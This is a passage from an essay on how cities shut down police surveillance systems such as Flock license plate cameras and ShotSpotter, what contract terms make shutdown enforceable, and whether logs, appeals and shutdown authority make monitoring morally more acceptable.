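Different people can make the decision. The police department in Winona, Minnesota, gave up its cameras on its own initiative. In St. Paul, the mayor and police chief announced the removal, as Medina (2026) reports in *St. Paul mayor, police chief announce removal of Flock cameras*. These decisions are quick, but a new mayor or chief can reverse them just as quickly unless the council also acts.

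San Diego's council reviews the police department's surveillance technologies every year and can withdraw its authorization for any of them. In October 2026 a committee voted to end the use of Flock cameras, but the full council still had to approve this and the mayor could veto it (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). News then broke that police had used the cameras in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim. The department said its rules allowed this and that it had used the cameras in six such investigations.

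Two more council members switched sides, giving opponents enough votes to override a veto, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The mayor announced that he wouldn't use his veto. The council moved its December review up to 16 November and voted 7–0 to end the authorization. Ludy (2026) reports in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* that the cameras will be gone by 1 February, 11 weeks after the vote.

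Chicago had no such agreement over ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to sounds resembling gunfire. Mayor Brandon Johnson had campaigned on ending its use, and announced in February 2024 that the city would do so that September. In May the council voted 34–14 to require its own approval before the city removed the system from any ward. In September it voted 33–14 to let the police superintendent sign a new contract, one vote short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. Johnson maintained that the council couldn't make the executive sign a contract. The existing contract ran out on 22 September, and the system was shut off.

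In both cities the permission to operate had an end date, and the side that wanted to stop won. A large majority of Chicago's council wanted to keep the microphones, but that required a signature from an administration that didn't want them. If the contract had renewed automatically, Johnson would have had to act to end it, and the council would have had more time and more ways to resist. A city that wants shutdown to be easy should therefore make permission expire regularly. But regular expiry also makes it easier for one branch of government to end a system that most elected officials support, which is a drawback if the system is useful.

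### What do the police lose?

Police departments say they lose a lot when the cameras are switched off. Plymouth's police credited the cameras with helping them detain suspects after a drive-by shooting and find a suspect in a domestic assault. The mayor, the only council member to vote against the shut-off, thought these benefits outweighed what he called Flock's bad publicity. Austin, Texas, ended its contract in June 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, its mayor said the following May that the cameras could have helped police find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree sooner. Flock says its technology aided about a million investigations in a year and helped find about 10,000 missing people.

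These examples show that the cameras are useful, but not how much worse off a city is without them. Suppose police used the cameras in 50 solved cases last year and would have solved 40 of them anyway from witnesses, phone records and other video. Without the cameras, police would have solved ten fewer cases. Flock's million investigations are like the 50 cases, and we don't know how many of them were solved only because of the cameras. In the Austin case, the claimed benefit was speed, which may matter much more during a shooting spree than in the investigation of an old burglary.

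The cameras might also prevent crimes. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) mentions a preliminary study suggesting that they can deter car theft. If they do, a list of solved cases understates what a city loses by switching them off, because the list leaves out the thefts they prevented. But some thieves may go to a town without cameras instead, in which case total thefts would fall by less than local thefts.

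Researchers could use the recent shut-offs to measure this by comparing car thefts and solved crimes in cities that dropped their cameras with those in similar cities that kept them. Councils may choose to stop when crime is low, which would skew the comparison. This is less of a problem in Winona, where thieves took all eight of the city's cameras around 1 August 2026, so local crime trends probably didn't determine when the cameras stopped working. One small city is too little evidence, but other places have also lost cameras to vandals.

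According to Winona Radio, Winona's police decided not to reinstall their cameras because of growing concern about trust in policing, even though the department said the cameras had helped solve numerous cases and nobody had misused them. If residents who distrust the police stop reporting crimes or giving evidence, the cameras could make some cases harder to solve while helping with others. This effect is even harder to measure than deterrence.

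Some cities try to keep the benefits of their cameras by restricting the system first, but this doesn't help much when residents doubt that the vendor will follow the restrictions. Police in Flagstaff, Arizona, cut the retention period to 14 days and limited sharing to two local agencies, but the council still voted to end the contract for the city's 36 cameras. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that the mayor told NPR she had hoped to keep the cameras with more safeguards, but that residents had lost trust in Flock.

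### Does the monitoring end?

Denver stopped using Flock in February 2026 and then hired Axon, the company that makes Tasers, to run its plate readers under new rules on how long to keep data and when to share it with federal authorities. The change may satisfy residents who objected to Flock's conduct, but it does less for those who objected to a record of everyone's movements, because Axon now keeps that record.

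Tempe at first seemed likely to do the same. In March 2026 its council approved a free 60-day trial of three Axon cameras as a possible alternative. By August the mayor had decided that the potential for abuse was too great, although he accepted that the cameras had helped police. The city said it wouldn't hire another company.

San Diego's history shows that a shut-off may not last. According to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), the city agreed a decade ago to spend $30 million on streetlight cameras, and public opposition ended the scheme. Yet in November 2026 the council was voting on streetlight cameras again, and it withdrew their authorization by 5–2. At the same meeting, it renewed its approval of dozens of other police surveillance technologies.

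The wording of a decision also affects which kinds of monitoring end. Flock says its fastest-growing business is now police drones, which can read license plates from the air. A vote to remove "Flock's cameras from city poles" would still let the police use these drones, or search other cities' cameras through accounts they still hold. A vote to stop collecting or searching license plate data, whoever supplies the equipment, would prohibit both.

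### What the contract should say

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rogelberg that many cities are in a "contractual trap" because they signed without realizing they had no legal or technical way to make Flock turn the cameras off.

| What went wrong | Term that would address it |
|---|---|
| Eugene's cameras ran for weeks after the order | The city gets its own control for stopping all recording, and a live count of pictures taken |
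| Plymouth waited more than a week for an answer | The notice takes effect when the city sends it, and recording stops within 24 hours |
| Crews reinstalled cameras in Dayton, Minnesota | Notice cancels every work order, and later work needs the city's written consent |
| Flock told Verona not to touch the cameras | The city may unplug and cover them at once, and take them down after ten days |
| Evanston risked owing $145,500 | The city may leave without proving a breach, for a fixed fee, and the contract never renews automatically |
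| A city can't see what remains on the servers | The vendor certifies deletion within 30 days, and an outside auditor may check |

Data sharing needs its own clause. Hillsborough, North Carolina, ended its relationship with Flock partly because the contract seemed to let the company give data to third parties whenever it had a "good faith belief" that it needed to. A city could require all sharing, including the vendor's own disclosures, to stop on the day of the notice unless a court orders a disclosure.

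The deletion clause should exempt the audit logs. In November, months after suspending its camera program, Dayton, Ohio, hired lawyers to find out who had known about improper searches of the cameras. If the vendor had erased the search records along with the pictures, much of the evidence would have been lost. The city should receive a complete copy of the logs before its account closes.

None of these terms will work if a vendor can break them cheaply. Evanston paid $48,500 a year for 19 cameras, or about $7 per camera per day. If the only penalty is a refund, a vendor that leaves all 19 running for an extra month loses about $4,000. With a penalty of $250 per camera per day, it would owe $142,500 for that month, nearly as much as Evanston stood to lose by leaving early.

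A vendor may charge more for a contract that the city can leave at any time, because it pays for the equipment and installation at the start and recovers the money over several years. An exit fee that is set in advance and shrinks each year would be a fair way to handle this, because the council would know before voting what it would cost to stop. Small cities may not have the bargaining power to get such terms alone, but several could negotiate together, or a state could require the terms in every contract.

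## Do these controls make it morally more acceptable to deploy monitoring?

A city could get all these contract terms and still be wrong to install the cameras. The terms make a bad deployment easier to end, but that doesn't justify starting one. A camera network with a log that somebody reads is presumably better than the same network without one, but it may still be worse than having no cameras.

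Three arguments favor the controls. They appeal to harm, to freedom and to responsibility, and they don't always agree about the same system.

### Less harm

The simplest argument that controls make monitoring more acceptable has two premises. The first is that wrongful stops, bans and benefit cuts are bad, and more of them are worse. The second is that controls help an operator find and end the underlying fault sooner. If both are true, a system does less harm with controls than without them, and is to that extent more acceptable.

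Suppose a fault causes five wrongful actions a week until someone detects it, decides what to do and switches the system off.

| | No control works | Only the log works | All the controls work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | 40 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Deciding to stop | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Switching off | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Total | 56 weeks | 20 weeks | 7 weeks |
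| **Wrongful actions** | **280** | **100** | **35** |

In this example, reading the log provides most of the benefit, because detection was the slowest stage. In other cases it would help very little. In March 2017, Australian officials had a tribunal decision explaining why Robodebt was unlawful, but they kept averaging people's incomes until late 2019. They needed someone with the power to make them stop, rather than a better log.

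Appeals also reduce harm by shortening it for each person. If 35 claimants wrongly lose their benefits, and a review restores them after three weeks instead of 30, the claimants together avoid 945 weeks without payments.

The argument is weak because it compares a faulty system with a worse one rather than with no system. Without monitoring, none of the 35 wrongful actions would have happened, so an operator still has to show that monitoring does enough good to outweigh them. A shutdown also ends whatever good the system does. If cameras lead police to two violent suspects a week, a needless seven-week shutdown means the cameras miss 14 of them.

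### Less arbitrary power

Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the political tradition called republicanism, thinks power can wrong people even when it does them no harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, people are free in Pettit's sense to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The usual example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. Republicans think this slave is unfree even though nobody is interfering with him, because his master could start whipping him tomorrow.

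The argument for controls starts from the premise that it is bad for people to live under arbitrary power, even if no one uses it against them. An operator that can watch people and act on what it sees has power over them. If they can effectively challenge how the operator uses that power, the power is less arbitrary and the monitoring is more acceptable.

Republican political theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Some say that power is not arbitrary if publicly known rules reliably control it. A police force with strict limits on its watchlist, and auditors who make sure it respects them, could satisfy that condition. Others say that the people subject to the power must control it themselves, at least indirectly. On that view, the police force would also have to give the people it watches some say over the limits.

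Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares voters, who propose policies, to authors, and people who challenge decisions to newspaper editors. Challengers must have "some prospect of success". A court can order police to take a man off a watchlist, just as an editor can reject an article. Writers also tone down their articles because they expect the editor to object, much as an officer may decide not to look up a former partner because an auditor would notice. An editor who could have stopped an article but let it through shares responsibility for it. Similarly, residents have some control over a camera policy that they could have challenged but chose not to.

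This explains how a right to appeal can benefit people who never use it. But people can't choose to let a decision stand if they don't know about it. Marci Bakely had no control over the searches for her car during the months she spent looking for a tracker. In Michigan, about 44,000 people didn't appeal fraud findings that turned out to be wrong, and many of them had never received proper notice. Robodebt's victims had a different problem, because they had a good chance of getting one debt cancelled but almost no chance of changing the policy.

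Republican theorists usually say that only agents can dominate people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of domination, so the operator holds the arbitrary power rather than the software. The vendor can hold it too. If a company can open a city's cameras to outsiders without asking, the city's residents depend on that company's goodwill, however well the city treats them.

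Appealing one finding does not limit the ability to monitor everyone. Horňanová (2024) argues in *How to be free when the state is watching* that a state's capacity for mass surveillance can dominate its citizens even if the state never uses it. On this view, switched-off cameras are still a problem if an official can turn them back on at will. Shutdown authority would reduce domination only if restarting the system also required the consent of someone outside the organization that operates it.

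*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) argues that if the people are strong enough to resist their government, they are also strong enough to dominate any individual. Suppose a town's voters can switch off its cameras at any time, but most of them like having cameras in a poor neighborhood where they don't live. The residents of that neighborhood are now at the mercy of the voters instead of the police. Individual appeals to an impartial court would help them, because a court can overrule the majority, but somebody would still have power over the court. Freedom in Pettit's sense comes in degrees, however, so a control can be worth having even if it leaves some domination in place.

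### Someone who understands the system

According to the argument from responsibility, it is wrong to expose people to serious harm for which nobody can properly answer, and controls make it more likely that somebody can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but intended the account to apply more widely.

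The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One example is software that was trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

A license plate camera can fail in the same way. Police want to stop stolen cars, but the system reports cars whose plates are on a list. These are usually the same cars, but if police return a car to its owner and nobody updates the list, the system keeps sending alerts because it only checks the list. A successful complaint exposes this kind of mistake, and it improves tracking if the operator then changes how it maintains the list.

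The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the engineers know that a face-matching threshold of 45 produces many false alerts, but assume that the police will catch them. The police commander accepts responsibility for every stop, but believes the software is almost never wrong. The condition fails because nobody has both kinds of understanding.

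Accountability in Bovens's sense begins when someone has to explain their conduct to a forum. Tracing has to work earlier, because it is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm. From a log of how often alerts turn out to be false, the commander can learn what the engineers know, and shutdown authority lets the commander act on it. A signed authorization form provides neither that knowledge nor the power to act on it.

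### Which excuses disappear

People who cause harm often say that they didn't know about it or couldn't stop it. Controls make both excuses harder to believe.

| Excuse | What weakens it | When it may still be good |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't know" | The operator had a log that showed the problem | The log left out the key fact, or finding it would have taken unreasonable effort |
| "I couldn't stop it" | The operator had the authority and a working switch | The vendor ignored the order, or stopping would have done more harm |
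| "Nobody complained" | The operator had a complaint procedure | Very rarely, because silence is weak evidence that all is well |

An officer in Katy, Texas, allegedly searched for a former partner more than 2,000 times. A police force that logs searches can't excuse missing this by saying it had no idea, as a force without a log truthfully could, because it could have checked the log.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account shows why that is a poor defense. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink earlier. Similarly, a police chief's ignorance in November may result from a decision in January not to assign anyone to read the log.

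A police chief can't avoid blame by keeping no log. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult. By that standard, a vendor that removes officers' names from the log it shows a police force is partly to blame for any misuse the force fails to detect as a result.

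The easier a problem was to find, the more blame an operator deserves for missing it. Nobody can read 20 million searches one by one, but a computer can quickly count the searches for each pair of user and plate and rank the totals. A user who has searched for one car 600 times would be near the top.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown. In 340 of the incidents that Perez classified, nobody used an available way to stop the system. If the people in charge knew about the harm, and stopping would not have caused something worse, they can't claim they were powerless.

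Controls can also shift blame onto the flagged person. Once an appeal exists, an official can tell a woman who paid a false debt that she should have contested it. That is unfair if she never received notice or couldn't get the evidence. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to show that its decision was fair, rather than the challenger having to prove it wrong. Robodebt did the reverse when it asked people for payslips that were several years old.

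### The nearest human and the missing human

When an automated system fails, blame often falls on whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation.

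Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, and the instrument the operators relied on gave a misleading reading. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

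In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognize her as one, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may well have been looking away from the road. Even so, the company had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that seldom requires intervention.

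When Sainsbury's staff ejected the wrong customer, both companies blamed the staff. They may have been right, but shop assistants don't choose the software, their training or how long they have to compare two faces. As Green argues, a human check can give an agency and its vendor someone to blame for a flawed system.

A badly designed log makes this more likely. If it records that officer 4471 confirmed a false match in nine seconds, but not who set the threshold or who decided that nine seconds was enough, an investigator will find only the officer's name. The log should also identify the people who made those earlier decisions.

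The timing of news coverage also affects who gets blamed. Elish contrasts Three Mile Island with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In the Therac-25 case, the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Scapegoating is more likely when reporters need a cause on the first day. An operator with good logs could give them a fuller account before one employee is blamed.

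Junior employees can still be at fault. The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson threatened him with arrest even though they already doubted the match. A fair test of blame is whether the person had the information, time and authority to act differently.

Whereas a crumple zone puts the blame on the wrong person, the danger that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004, which he called a responsibility gap, is that nobody is responsible. If a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do. It then seems unfair to blame any of them for a particular result, and the machine can't take the blame either.

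Ordinary monitoring systems probably don't leave much of a gap in responsibility. An operator can know that a face-matching system will confuse about one in every 1,000 passers-by with a wanted man, even though nobody can predict which ones. Whoever accepts that rate is responsible for the risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result.

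A responsibility gap could still open if a vendor kept updating the software and the error rate rose unnoticed. Logging the software version and the outcome of each alert would make the change visible. Even careful people will miss some defects, and then perhaps nobody deserves blame. The law can still make the operator pay compensation, because some forms of liability don't require fault.

### Harm without error

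The most basic objection is that monitoring harms people even when it makes no mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes chilling effects, in which people avoid lawful activities such as protests because they fear what the state may do with its records, now or under a later government. Someone who stays home for this reason has no finding to contest, and the audit log does not record their decision.

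Defenders can reply that people's fear depends on what they expect the operator to do. If an operator deletes most data within a day, and outsiders confirm it, people have less to fear. This is a good reply, but it works only if people know about the controls and believe in them. It also doesn't help those who object to being watched at all. For them, the harm builds up even when nothing goes wrong, and of the three controls, only shutting the system down would end it.

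### Do safeguards help monitoring to spread?

After the Metropolitan Police won a court case over live facial recognition in April 2026, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, said its use of the technology was "lawful and supported by strong safeguards", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The force then planned more cameras. Critics worry that safeguards help sell monitoring, and that each new set of rules makes the next expansion easier to approve.

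In the harm calculation, controls cut the wrongful actions from one faulty deployment from 280 to 35, a factor of eight. If they also persuade councils to approve more than eight times as many deployments with similar faults, total wrongful actions will rise. The benefits may rise too, so this doesn't settle whether controls make monitoring more acceptable, but their success at one site can't show that they reduce harm overall.

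Monitoring can spread to new uses as well as new sites. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for security, national service and rationing. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using them, for purposes as minor as collecting a parcel.

Removing safeguards to keep monitoring unpopular would leave the people whom existing systems flag without protection. It is better to keep the safeguards and make the operator justify each expansion separately. It also helps to be precise about what a safeguard or a court ruling has established. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026) explains that the claimants in the London case didn't argue that facial recognition was inherently unlawful. Their defeat therefore doesn't show that London should have more cameras.

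*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) discusses the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions by the social media company Meta. The paper argues that good procedures can justify how a company uses its power, but can't justify the company having that power. Similarly, a shop with an excellent appeals process would still have to justify keeping a private list of suspects.

### When an audit becomes a ritual

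The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often produce comfort rather than knowledge. Auditors check whether an organization has a system of controls instead of examining its work, and the organization learns to produce the paperwork they want. A police auditor might confirm every month that each search has a case number, while officers enter made-up numbers.

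Marx (2013), in *An Ethics for the New (and Old) Surveillance*, expects people to apply surveillance tools in a "ritualized fashion", particularly when an outside body such as the government or an insurer requires it. The same could easily happen to checks on surveillance. That is awkward for reformers, because if nobody carries out voluntary audits, the obvious solution is to make them compulsory.

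But an audit can be more than a ritual. Suppose 1 percent of a force's searches are improper, and an auditor compares 300 random searches with their case files. If the auditor recognizes every improper search in the sample, the chance of finding none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A clean result would therefore be evidence that misuse is rarer than 1 percent, while counting filled-in boxes would provide almost no evidence. Power's criticism is a reason to ask what the auditor compared and whether anything changed as a result.

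### People who can't appeal

The people operators watch most are often the least able to complain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which camera operators disproportionately watched young people, men and ethnic minorities "for no obvious reason". When operators watch a group more, they find more wrongdoing in it, which seems to confirm the stereotype.

Appeals can then make the distribution of harm less equal even as they reduce the total. Suppose two districts each have 100 wrongful findings, and appeals correct 40 in the richer district and five in the poorer one. The number of uncorrected findings falls from 200 to 155, but the poorer district's share rises from 50 to 61 percent.

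This is a problem for Pettit's theory, which requires that everyone have an equal opportunity to contest decisions. The best reply is for operators to stop relying on complaints. An operator can review a random sample of findings, and when one person wins an appeal, it can reopen every case with the same fault. If Australia had done this after the first tribunal rulings, people who never appealed would have gained as much as those who did. If an operator refuses to do this, its appeal procedure mostly helps people who would have managed fairly well without it.

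### A bad purpose, well logged

Suppose a government uses license plate cameras to find out who attends a banned church. The system is unjust even if the cameras never misread a plate, every search has a reason and a case number, and a driver whom police mistake for someone else can have the record corrected within a week. Its accuracy makes it worse, because it helps the government identify churchgoers.

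Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a morally good system, because people can be fully in control of a system and use it for wrong ends. A commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack with an autonomous weapon satisfies both of their conditions for such control, which is why the commander is guilty.

Defenders of controls can argue that logs at least reveal what monitoring is used for. Americans learned from search logs that police had used license plate cameras to look for protesters, and some cities then gave up their cameras. This works where outsiders can see the logs and have the power to act. In the church example, the government holds the logs, appoints the reviewers and decides whether to shut the system down, so better records would only help it find worshippers more efficiently.

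### Two towns with the same cameras

Two imaginary towns, Northtown and Southtown, install identical cameras with the same bad setting, which causes each town to wrongly stop five people a week. The towns have also adopted identically worded policies.

| What the policy promises | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| An audit of the log | A clerk checks a random sample every week | Nobody has opened the log |
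| A review of complaints | An outside panel answers within two weeks | The officer who confirmed the match replies eventually |
| Power to stop | The commander can cut the power | The commander has to ask the vendor, which is slow to answer |

If Northtown takes seven weeks to end the fault and Southtown takes 56, the argument from harm clearly favors Northtown. But if a reporter happens to expose Southtown's fault and public anger forces the town to end it after seven weeks too, each town will have wrongly stopped 35 people.

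On Pettit's view, Southtown was still worse, because its residents depended on a reporter's curiosity. Some critics who think domination is only another name for the risk of interference can agree, since Southtown ran a much greater risk of a long failure. The two views would disagree about Southtown only if its police chief were so conscientious that the risk was equally low without any working controls. Republicans would compare this chief to the kindly master. But it is hard to keep the risk equal, because chiefs retire and a successor may be worse. In practice, the arguments from harm and from freedom will usually support the same controls.

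The towns also differ in who is to blame. Northtown's chief looked for faults and acted on what the clerk found. Southtown's chief could have found the same fault in the log but never had anyone open it.

Southtown may even be worse than a town that admits it has no controls. If Southtown's council approved the cameras only because the police promised audits, the empty promise helped cause every wrongful stop. Council members who never asked to see an audit share the blame.

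### Necessary, sufficient or one factor among several?

Having these controls is not enough to justify deploying a monitoring system, as the example of the banned church shows. Nor do they justify a system that is harmless but useless, such as one that scans half a million railway passengers and leads directly to no arrests. Marx similarly holds that an organization's ability to use a technique competently is not enough reason to adopt it.

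These controls are not strictly necessary, because some deployments can be justified without them. If a child has just disappeared, police may reasonably search an hour of station footage with software that has no appeal procedure. A system that only counts cars and can't identify anyone doesn't need an appeal procedure either.

When a monitoring system runs for years and leads officials to act against people, its justification depends on facts that can change, such as how often it is wrong and how much good it does. The operator needs a way to learn these facts to know whether the system is still justified, and a way to stop it if it isn't. Some working form of all three controls therefore seems close to necessary for this kind of system.

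The usual test of necessity in surveillance ethics supports this conclusion. The philosopher John Lango, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts an action as necessary if there is no feasible alternative or if the alternatives are worse. Using the same cameras with better controls is usually a feasible and less harmful alternative. An operator that could afford the controls but leaves them out therefore fails the test, however useful its cameras are.

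Controls are also one factor in proportionality, which is whether a system does enough good to justify its harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system does 100 units of good, while being watched does people 60 units of harm and errors and misuse do another 70. The total harm is 130, so the system is disproportionate. If controls reduce the harm from errors and misuse to 10, the total falls to 70 and the system becomes proportionate. But if being watched does 110 units of harm, the system is disproportionate even with perfect controls.

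Nobody can measure these quantities so neatly, and some people reject the whole method. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, may accept watching everyone in a shopping street in order to catch a few thieves. A deontologist, who gives priority to duties and rights, will ask what each passer-by has done to justify being watched. Logs and appeals are no answer to that question, because at most they show that the operator takes the passer-by's rights seriously after the watching has begun.

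If a system was approved partly because it had working controls, the approval should end when those controls stop working. A council could write into its decision that permission ends if three months pass without an audit or the vendor ignores an order to stop, and that the cameras stay off until the operator has fixed the problem.
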